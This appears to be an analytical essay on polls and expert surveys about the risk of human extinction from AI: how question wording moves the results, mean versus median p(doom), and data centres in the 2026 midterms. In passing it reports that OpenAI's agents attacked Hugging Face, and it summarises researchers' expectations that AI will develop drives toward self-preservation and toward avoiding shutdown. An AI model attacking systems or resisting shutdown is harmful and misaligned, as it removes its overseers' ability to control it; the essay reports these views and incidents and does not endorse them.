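In Russia the oldest people were the most likely to call the fears justified. Sixty-eight per cent of those over 60 did, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30. Americans showed the opposite pattern. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 60 per cent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 or over. Young Americans were also more concerned than old ones in the AP-NORC poll. Part of the contrast may come from the questions, since an older person may readily believe that technology is getting out of hand without expecting it to wipe out the human race.

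There is less evidence from Britain. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in September 2026, after a week of warnings from the industry. But the impact of AI includes jobs, schools and much else, so the finding can't be compared with either the Russian answers or Quinnipiac's. To compare countries properly, pollsters would need to ask the same question in each at about the same time. Until they do, the American figures are a poor guide to opinion in China or the rest of Europe.

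### How the wording moves the result

Much depends on the milder answers, which pollsters usually add to the strong ones to get a headline figure.

| Poll | All worried answers | Strongest answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 38% very concerned |
| Politico, September 2026 | 63% at least a moderate risk | 17% almost certain |
| Russian Field, November 2026 | 59% fears justified | 18% definitely justified |
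| YouGov, June 2025 | 43% very or somewhat concerned | 16% very concerned |
| YouGov, April 2023 | 46% very or somewhat concerned | 18% very concerned |

Quinnipiac's 38 per cent is more than double YouGov's figures for the same answer. The events of 2026 may explain some of the difference, but the questions also differed. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, while YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race. It is easier to be very concerned about a potential threat than about an actual extinction.

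Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, pointed out that people who say they are "concerned" about extinction from AI might be reporting how likely they think it is, how bad it would be or how anxious they feel. It therefore asked about worry and likelihood separately in an online survey of 2,444 American adults in April 2023, which it published on the Effective Altruism Forum. The group estimated that 72 per cent worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. An estimated 9 per cent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22 per cent thought so for the next 50 years.

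In the same month, 44 per cent of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, in a question with no time limit. The lack of a time limit probably explains much of the difference from Rethink Priorities' results, because someone who expects disaster in 200 years would say yes to YouGov and no to both of Rethink Priorities' questions. It can't explain the whole difference, because the two surveys also used different panels and answer scales.

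The same problem affects the polls of 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The September figures are more than twice as high, and the summer's incidents came in between, but the same pattern could appear even if nobody had changed their mind. A voter who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could honestly tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, Politico that the risk is moderate and The Argument that extinction isn't likely.

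Pollsters also have to allow for agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever an interviewer suggests. Naming a danger may have a similar effect, because it implies that the danger is worth worrying about. In April 2023, YouGov asked people about the end of the human race before mentioning any causes, and 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. YouGov then asked about AI causing it, and 46 per cent were concerned. The second figure should not be higher, since anyone worried that AI will end the human race is also worried about the human race ending. A quarter were concerned about an alien invasion causing it, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes YouGov listed, which suggests that some people will express concern about almost anything on a list.

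People may also hide their fears to avoid sounding unhinged. Rethink Priorities asked its respondents to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction by AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13 per cent, a little above the 9 per cent who said so themselves. Some respondents may have hidden their own fears, or the guesses may have been wrong.

Question order mattered less than critics expected. In early April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults its extinction question after asking them about AI overtaking human intelligence and about the pause letter, which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suspected that the earlier questions had frightened people, so YouGov repeated the extinction question with 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April. This time it asked about the pause letter afterwards and dropped the question about intelligence.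 It also let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10 per cent did. The result was 46 per cent in both polls.

That is reassuring, although YouGov changed several things at once, and the changes could have cancelled each other out. The retest began with questions about humanity ending within 10, 100 or 1,000 years, which might have been as unsettling as the letter.

The way a pollster describes AI can affect the answers. In January 2023 Monmouth University described it as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9 per cent of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that description, and the figure was 48 per cent. A computer that thinks for itself sounds more threatening than a chatbot, but Rethink Priorities also offered more answers to choose from, so the wording may not explain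 the whole difference.

The polls also differ in method. The Quinnipiac University Poll normally has live interviewers call random telephone numbers, while Politico, Reuters/Ipsos and YouGov survey people online. Online panels might exaggerate fear of AI if they contain too many heavy users of it. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 63 per cent of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used them. But Quinnipiac found more concern than any of the online polls, so an excess of heavy AI users can't be the main reason the figures are high.

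Polls call for more caution when the sponsor has a cause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which wants a prohibition on superintelligence, reported that half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". That condition makes it easy to agree. Many people who are calm about flying would still say that an airline without proper safeguards was very likely to crash a plane. The question doesn't measure whether people expect the safeguards to be missing. An AI company could just as easily get a more optimistic answer by asking about advanced AI "developed responsibly". A sponsor's sympathies don't always decide the result, though. Many effective altruists worry a great deal about AI, yet the survey on their forum produced some of the lowest figures for fear of extinction.

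### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The share was 59 per cent in a Fox News poll in January 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 71 per cent in an Economist/YouGov poll in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC found 64 per cent in October. These figures come from three different pollsters, so the differences between them shouldn't count as a trend.

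Support for slowing or pausing AI development depends on the choices people are given. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent said slowing development would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad. When Politico offered a starker choice, 48 per cent said AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 per cent wanted it to continue because of the benefits. Trump voters were nearly evenly split, with 44 per cent for a pause and 40 per cent for continuing, while Harris voters favoured a pause by 58 to 28.

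In a Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent of respondents wanted American companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47 per cent chose the middle option of slowing down. CBS News also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. A campaigner for a ban could cite the combined 77 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll, and an opponent could cite the 70 per cent who didn't choose to stop, but both figures include the people who chose to slow down, who agree with neither side.

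The 30 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll chose to stop until someone can evaluate the systems' safety, which is less than the ban some safety advocates want. Some of them might think a few months of independent tests would be enough, a position closer to Amodei's plan than to the Future of Life Institute's open-ended prohibition. Others may believe that nobody will ever be able to evaluate such systems, in which case they do want something like a ban.

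Polls in 2023 also found more support for a pause, but they can't fairly be compared with later results because they asked about a smaller step. Their questions concerned a short pause or only some kinds of research, rather than declaring AI good enough and halting there. YouGov's April 2023 retest randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57 per cent when the question gave no arguments, 61 per cent when it mentioned the technology leaders who had signed the letter, and 60 per cent when it also included their critics' view. Each version went to only about 330 people, so the differences could be chance. Rethink Priorities, which told people that technology leaders disagreed, found 51 per cent in favour.

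Some pollsters mention a trade-off. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". When Reuters/Ipsos asked which mattered more for the United States, 73 per cent chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent chose keeping a lead over other countries. These large majorities are hard to reconcile with politicians' claims that voters want to win the race whatever the consequences. But the trade-off was abstract, because respondents weren't told how much slower progress would be and didn't have to give up a product they use.

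People can want to slow AI down without rejecting it. In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported that 49.5 per cent of Americans disagreed with the statement that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. The real figure may be a little higher, because people tend to agree with survey statements. But only 35.6 per cent agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI.

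People who want a slowdown may also have other dangers in mind. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job, and he pictured self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*. If someone with both worries says that AI is moving too fast, it's unclear whether he wants protection from unemployment, killer robots or both.

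## How much that fear weighs against other concerns

Few American voters bring up AI unprompted. Between 6 and 12 July 2026, Pew asked registered voters to say in their own words which issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reported that 29 per cent named an economic issue, including 15 per cent who named the cost of living. Nine per cent named government ethics and reform, and 7 per cent named immigration. AI was not among the issues named by 4 per cent or more.

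That is consistent with the polls on human survival, since people can be concerned about a danger when a pollster describes it and still not think of it when the subject is Congress. People are also more likely to answer this question with problems that a local representative might do something about. The survey ended four days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, so later news could have moved AI up the list.

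In an October CNN poll, voters named economic problems most often as their main concern. The only other problems that more than 10 per cent named were government corruption (19 per cent) and the state of American democracy (18 per cent), according to the Romanian channel Antena 3 CNN. So a month after Coxon's resignation, AI was the main concern of at most one voter in ten.

Asking people for their single top issue leaves out voters who put AI second. Pollsters get much higher figures when they read out a list and ask people to rate each issue. These are some results from Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published on 8 October.

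| "Very important" to the midterm vote | Backing Democrats | Backing Republicans | All registered voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 88% | 82% | 84% |
| Future of democracy | 85% | 69% | 73% |
| Healthcare | 82% | 53% | 68% |
| Immigration | 53% | 72% | 59% |
| Energy policy | 62% | 48% | 54% |
| Gun policy | 40% | 54% | 45% |
| Artificial intelligence | 54% | 34% | 44% |
| Environment and climate | 66% | 15% | 41% |

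AI's rank of 11th out of 16 issues is more informative than the 44 per cent who called it very important, because voters could call as many issues very important as they liked. The 20-point gap between the parties is twice the gap Politico found on whether AI might destroy humanity, which suggests many Democrats have other reasons for caring about AI.

*Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), a September report for the polling group Navigator Research, found that 16 per cent of Americans named AI as a policy priority. That was more than double the share in December 2025 but still far below the shares for the cost of living and jobs.

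The figure that makes concern about AI look most important to voters comes from Quinnipiac's September poll. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to back a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails on AI. But that question presents AI as the only difference between two candidates. In a real election, candidates also disagree about prices, immigration and the president, so a voter who wants stricter guardrails may still choose the candidate whose AI policy they like less.

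All these figures are for AI as a whole. The share of voters who care this much about losing control of it must be smaller, because some of the voters counted are thinking about jobs or electricity bills.

### Jobs, and who gets the final say

Americans are more certain about job losses than about most of AI's other effects. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports on a survey with Bentley University, found that 79 per cent expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71 per cent expected fewer jobs over 20 years. Pew's figure is lower even though it covers a longer period, but 14 per cent of its respondents said they weren't sure.

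In June, Reuters/Ipsos asked 4,531 adults about their fears for their own households, rather than whether they expected job losses in general. Fifty-three per cent said they worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, and 37 per cent said they did not. *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the worry was spread fairly evenly across ages and education levels.

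This 53 per cent and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent don't show that Americans worry more about extinction than about unemployment, because one question is about a particular household and the other is about a potential threat to everybody. To rank the two worries, a pollster would have to ask people to choose between them in the same question. Quinnipiac did this for only one pair of dangers, and found that more people feared humans misusing AI than feared autonomous agents.

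Rutgers researchers surveyed 5,154 adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026 about a more ordinary kind of control, the use of AI to decide on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. In each case fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, and between 45 and 54 per cent didn't want AI involved at all, according to *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

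People clearly care about keeping humans in charge, at least when the decision is about them. But a bank that regrets handing its loan decisions to AI can take them back, so this isn't what safety researchers mean by loss of control. Some of the 8 in 10 adults who told AP-NORC that AI must stay under human control may have been thinking of decisions like loans rather than a superintelligence that no one can stop.

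### The data-centre election

AI mattered in the midterm elections of November 2026 mostly because of data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. They need a great deal of land, water and electricity. The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all campaigned against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited voters' anger over data centres with helping Democrats win Congress, while well-funded groups that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

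Voters were even clearer when they could decide the matter directly, approving 40 of 41 local and state measures to limit data centres. These included a ban on building them in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

The exit polls seem to differ on how much AI data centres mattered to voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that they were a major factor for more than half of voters. In the CNN Voter Poll, fewer than 3 in 10 of those who voted for a Democratic House candidate called them crucial. Of the same voters, 62 per cent called government corruption crucial and 59 per cent the cost of living, according to Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*. About as many called data centres crucial as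 immigration enforcement, which was at 28 per cent.

The two figures probably differ mostly because voters can consider a factor major without considering it crucial. They may come from the same interviews, because the research company SSRS ran a single exit poll in 2025 for CBS News, CNN and four other news organisations. SSRS also conducted CNN's 2026 poll, so neither result should count as independent confirmation of the other. CNN's figure excludes Republican voters, who rated AI as less important in Pew's survey, so the share of all voters who called data centres crucial was probably even lower.

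Both figures are about data centres, so neither measures fear of losing control. People's own explanations are more useful. In August, the survey researchers whose article Talking Points Memo republished asked 1,000 adults about building data centres in their communities, and 65 per cent were opposed. Asked why, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of electricity and water. Another 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, and one of them wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment". Even if everyone in that last group was thinking about loss of control, which is unlikely, far more people mentioned the environment, quality of life or the cost of electricity and water.

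Where people live seems to matter too. Among people living within about a mile of a data centre, the share who planned to vote Democratic rose from 54 to 61 per cent between May and October, while the national share rose only from 53 to 55 per cent, according to Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026). Fear of losing control of AI can't easily explain the difference, because an AI that nobody could stop would be just as dangerous to people living far from a data centre. However, polls have few respondents who live that close to one, so the figures for this group can fluctuate.

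Some people support AI development but not a data centre near their home. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which nearly 55 per cent of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, but only 29 per cent would support a data centre within 10 miles of home. At least a quarter of them must therefore want development to continue without supporting a data centre nearby.

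The backlash also began before the summer's incidents. In November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Democrats unseated two Republicans on the commission that regulates Georgia's utilities. The power company had raised its bills six times in two years. AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) quotes a voter from the Atlanta suburbs who backed the Democrats because she wanted "more affordable pricing".

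There is some evidence on the other side. CBS News found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. Voters who fear losing control of AI have no say in how OpenAI trains its models, but they may get to vote on a data centre, and voting against it is a reasonable way to slow the industry down. The August survey suggests that such voters are a minority of data centre opponents, though it came before the September warnings and there may be more of them now.

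It's also hard to tell how many votes the issue changed. In the August survey, people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. But Trump had loudly promoted data centres, and some people may have opposed them because they were already against him. In July, 42 per cent of registered voters told Pew they thought of their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on the president and said the cost of living was crucial for majorities of women, Latinos and young voters.

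### Who trusts the people giving the warnings

In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 3 per cent of Americans said they had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21 per cent said some, 29 per cent said not so much and 45 per cent said none at all. Gallup found that 27 per cent of Americans had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30 to 20 per cent. Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, so Americans don't seem to trust companies that only buy the technology much more than they trust the people who sell it.

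People who suspect that Amodei and Altman talk about danger to impress investors may discount their warnings. Others may believe them and be more frightened because they don't trust these men to control the danger. Company heads usually say both that the technology is dangerous and that their company will be careful with it, and a suspicious listener can easily believe only the first claim.

Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent of people are concerned about human survival and 74 per cent have little or no trust in the leaders, so at least 47 per cent must be in both groups (73 + 74 − 100). Distrust hasn't removed the concern for these people, but the figures don't show whether it increased their fear, reduced it or made no difference.

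Neither Quinnipiac nor Gallup separated these effects. Researchers could start by comparing how concerned people are when they trust the leaders and when they don't, but this wouldn't show which attitude came first. To find that out, they would have to give the same warning to randomly assigned groups, telling some it came from a company head and others it came from an independent scientist.

People may trust the technology more than its makers. In the Rutgers survey, 46 per cent had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, nearly double the share who told Quinnipiac they trusted the leaders. But the Rutgers survey used online volunteers rather than a random sample, so it may over-represent people who are comfortable with technology.

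Politicians aren't an obvious alternative for people who distrust the companies. In Pew's July survey, 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, compared with at most 33 per cent on any of the other 11 subjects. After the midterms, about half of Democratic House voters told CNN that neither party could handle AI better, even though many had just voted for candidates who campaigned against data centres.

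### Voting, paying and giving up AI

A voter who fears losing control of AI but trusts neither party has no clear way to express that fear by voting, so the midterms may understate how strong it is. A better test would be a primary between two candidates who agree about prices and data centres but disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. A state ballot measure on outside testing would also help, as would an exit poll with separate questions on AI escaping human control and on data centres.

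People's habits suggest that the worry is fairly shallow. Rutgers found that the share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50 per cent in November 2024 to 72 per cent in the summer of 2026. Half of all adults said they were worried about AI, as did 48 per cent of those who used it every day. If worry were making many people give up AI, daily users should be noticeably less worried than everyone else. Use also grew even though the share of adults who said AI made them angry rose from 19 to 30 per cent over the same period.

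Still, continued use is weak evidence that people aren't afraid. Nearly a third of employed adults told the Rutgers researchers that their job requires AI. Anyone else who cancels a subscription loses something useful and makes almost no difference to what OpenAI or Anthropic builds next. Company heads defend carrying on in the same way, but the argument is far more convincing from a single customer than from the head of one of the few companies that can build such systems.

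Asking people about money would be a fairer test if the question named a specific sum. A pollster could ask chatbot users whether they would pay another $5 a month to a company that let outside inspectors halt its training. It would be better still to offer chatbots with and without this safeguard and count how many people paid the extra $5, because saying they would pay doesn't commit them to it.

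Votes against data centres come closest to showing that people will give up money because of this fear. In CBS News polling earlier in 2026, more people expected a data centre to help local tax revenue than to hurt it. Communities that turn one away may therefore be giving up money, but mostly to protect their water, their quiet and their electricity bills. A town that rejected a silent data centre offering cheap power, because of what the AI inside it might do, would be much stronger evidence of fear.

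## How the public compares with AI researchers and forecasters

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public is. In a 2025 Pew survey in the United States, 56 per cent of AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of adults, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). But in a different survey, 51 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something about as bad.

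These results are consistent, because people can expect a good outcome and still see a real chance of a terrible one, as a surgeon might with an operation that has a one in ten chance of killing the patient. They also mean the public could be more worried than researchers about AI's general effects without being more worried about extinction.

### General harm

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, found a gap in Germany like the one Pew found. They asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate a random 15 of 71 short scenarios about what AI might do, from creating many jobs to regarding humans as a threat. Participants rated how likely, risky and beneficial each scenario was, and how good or bad it was overall. On average, the experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and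 more beneficial than the public did.

The experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did when judging a scenario overall, so some of the gap would remain even if both groups agreed on how dangerous AI was. The two groups broadly agreed about AI making medical diagnoses and about criminals using AI, but not about AI deciding legal cases or making political decisions.

Experts may be calmer because they know more, or because people who like AI are more likely to make a career of it. Brauner and colleagues cite earlier research on nanotechnology in which laypeople also saw more risk than specialists, and differences in values explained part of the gap. Experts aren't always calmer, though, since health specialists tend to worry more than the public about smoking and obesity.

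Pew and Brauner's team both collected their answers before the incidents of summer 2026. Between 1 and 9 October, after those incidents, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published on AI. Of these, 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good and 29 per cent expected it to be bad, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About a week earlier, 53 per cent of Americans had told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The questions are different, and even a random sample of 103 has a margin of error of about 10 points. But the two larger studies also found the public more negative than researchers, so the public is almost certainly more worried about AI's general effects.

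The public is also keener than researchers to slow AI development. In December 2024, according to Portfolio, 34 per cent of researchers said that faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent preferred slower progress and 29 per cent the current pace. Nearly 40 per cent of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow the most advanced systems. In October 2026, 64 per cent of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Some of them may not want anyone to slow it, but the difference is large.

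Researchers also take seriously the harms that the public fears. In a December 2024 survey about the next 30 years, 83 per cent saw reason for substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes. Seventy-seven per cent said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and around 70 per cent about dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses. Only 46 per cent saw reason for that much concern about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Americans also ranked human misuse of AI above agents acting on their own when Quinnipiac made them choose between the two.

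### What machine-learning researchers say about extinction

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. In both 2016 and 2022, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", as AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported. (Half of the answers lie at or below the median and half at or above it.)

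*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the next survey, which AI Impacts ran in 2023. It asked its 2,778 respondents for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was again 5 per cent. Disempowerment could mean that people survive but never again decide their own future, so a researcher who answered 5 per cent may think extinction alone is less likely than that.

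According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey had four differently worded questions about outcomes similar to extinction, and everyone who completed it answered two of them. The median answer was 5 per cent on three of the questions and 10 per cent on the other, which AI Impacts treats as evidence that the result is robust.

The version of the question with the higher median was about a disaster caused by people's inability to control AI. Such a disaster can't be more likely than an AI disaster in general, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause one. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no one gave contradictory answers, but the result suggests that naming loss of control as the cause makes a disaster seem more likely. Naming AI as the cause may have had a similar effect in YouGov's 2023 poll.

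The latest survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Portfolio reported that the median answer to the general question rose to 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, which 1,489 researchers answered, 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of such a disaster and 26 per cent at least a 25 per cent chance.

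In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent of researchers thought that AI that outperforms people at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Of those optimists, 48 per cent still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. So about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48) expected things to go well overall but also saw a real risk of catastrophe, and they would appear unworried in Pew's survey but alarmed in AI Impacts'.

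Few researchers seem to treat extinction as their main worry. Portfolio describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their primary concern when answering in their own words. Voters rarely bring up AI unless asked about it.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

The mean p(doom) in the 2023 survey was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median. A few high answers can produce such a gap. Suppose ten researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 per cent. The two middle answers are both 5, so the median is 5 per cent, but the high answers raise the mean to 16.4 per cent.

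The two most worried people account for 120 of those 164 points. Without them, the mean would fall from 16.4 to 5.5 per cent, but the median only from 5 to 3.5 per cent. Low answers can't balance theirs out, because nobody can answer less than zero. The real answers were similarly spread out. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of the 1,321 answers to the general question ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

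The median better shows what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is more useful if you believe every researcher is equally likely to be right. If you picked one of the ten at random and trusted their figure, the overall chance of catastrophe would be 16.4 per cent. Using the mean is a reasonable way to decide how much to spend on prevention, but it gives a lot of influence to a few people with extreme views, who may be wrong.

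Confusing the median with the mean can make a small rise look large. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called the 2023 median of 5 per cent the "mean prediction". A reader who compared that figure with the 2024 mean of 18 per cent would think researchers' fears had more than tripled, when the mean had risen by about two points.

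The median doubled over the same period, but that exaggerates the change too, as researchers became more worried but probably not twice as worried. If the two invented researchers who answered 5 per cent both switched to 10, the median would double to 10 per cent, while the mean would rise only from 16.4 to 17.4. Something like this probably happened in the real survey, because people tend to give round numbers, and the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a small group in the middle changes its mind. In 2024, 51 per cent of researchers gave an answer of at least 10 per cent, so the median would have been lower if a few more had answered below 10. IFLScience quotes a range of 41 to 51 per cent for roughly the same share in 2023, depending on the wording.

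### Forecasters and other expert groups

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events a few months or years away. The Forecasting Research Institute brought some of them together with specialists in a tournament on threats to humanity and published the results in 2023. The specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century near 3 per cent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The superforecasters' estimate was roughly a tenth of that.

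The specialists' 3 per cent is lower than the machine-learning authors' 5 or 10 per cent, but the specialists weren't necessarily less worried, because the questions differed. In the tournament, they estimated only the risk of extinction this century, whereas AI Impacts' general question also covered disempowerment and had no deadline.

Superforecasters see less risk even though recent evidence suggests they expect faster progress than experts or the public do. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The superforecasters may also have raised their estimates of the risk since the tournament.

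Of these groups, the public worries most about AI in general but expects it to improve most slowly. Portfolio reports that in 71 per cent of the institute's forecasts, the public expected less progress than experts did. People's fear therefore can't come mainly from overestimating how fast AI will improve. They may expect less benefit from each advance, or trust AI companies less.

A panel of 272 experts gave much higher figures, but for a different kind of event. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts rate risks anonymously, see how the others reasoned and revise their answers. In late 2025 the panel judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. The chance was 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21 per cent for AI-enabled cyberattacks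 and weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*.

A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The botnet that Amodei warned about in September would qualify because of its financial losses, even if it killed no one. The 21.5 per cent is therefore not comparable to a p(doom). The percentages for different risks also can't meaningfully be added together, because one cyberattack could count under several of them.

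Safety researchers tend to give higher estimates of existential risk than other groups. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reported on a 2021 survey of people who work on AI safety, and a commenter pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys with somewhat similar questions had all produced notably lower estimates. Safety researchers have thought about the problem more than most people, but many of them took up the work because they already believed AI was dangerous, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

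People outside the field who take an interest in the subject can be just as alarmed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 per cent when the audience at a Harvard event was asked an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question beforehand. The organisers had changed the wording a little and offered ranges instead of asking for a number, but the difference from AI Impacts' own results is probably mostly due to who attends an event about AI risk.

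### Tools or agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these numbers. He emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and 111 replied, most of them academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and he examined which answers tended to occur together.

Beliefs fell into two groups. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off an AI that behaved badly, and that others exaggerated the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These are tendencies, so many people will have held some beliefs from each group.

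The whole sample was divided on the main points. Thirty-five per cent agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, and 51 per cent expected self-preservation drives to emerge. Forty-three per cent called the catastrophic risks overstated, but 77 per cent said technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least 20 per cent must have agreed with both statements (43 + 77 − 100). The two views are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent could think a 50 per cent estimate is overstated and still want researchers to be concerned.

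Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract says that just 21 per cent had heard of it, which conflicts with the 37 per cent who knew at least a little about it.) A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only its name.

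The least worried people knew the least about these ideas, and Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining their concepts better. But people could easily know less because they are less worried, since someone who thinks runaway AI is science fiction has little reason to read about it. Including safety researchers also strengthens the correlation between knowledge and worry, because they learn the vocabulary for their job and are more worried than everyone else. The sample included only about ten of them, most from one Cambridge fellowship.

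The unfamiliarity still affects how much weight an expert's opinion deserves. A researcher can be excellent at training image classifiers without ever having considered why an AI system might resist being switched off, and may be only slightly better informed on that question than an interested voter. But the safety researchers knew slightly less than the other researchers about some standard machine-learning methods, so neither group had all the relevant knowledge.

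### Who answers, and when

AI Impacts invited people who had published in one of six leading journals and conferences in 2023. The rule is clear and fair, but it selects for skill at machine-learning research rather than at forecasting or judging danger. It probably also leaves out many people at frontier companies, which have been publishing less there. These people know the newest systems best and have the most money at stake, so including them could have moved the results in either direction.

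*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts also have no track record on human-level AI and that their answers change a lot with the wording. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance by 2042. When it asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain as a considered view about the future. Researchers who are this inconsistent about dates are unlikely to be more precise about the chance of extinction.

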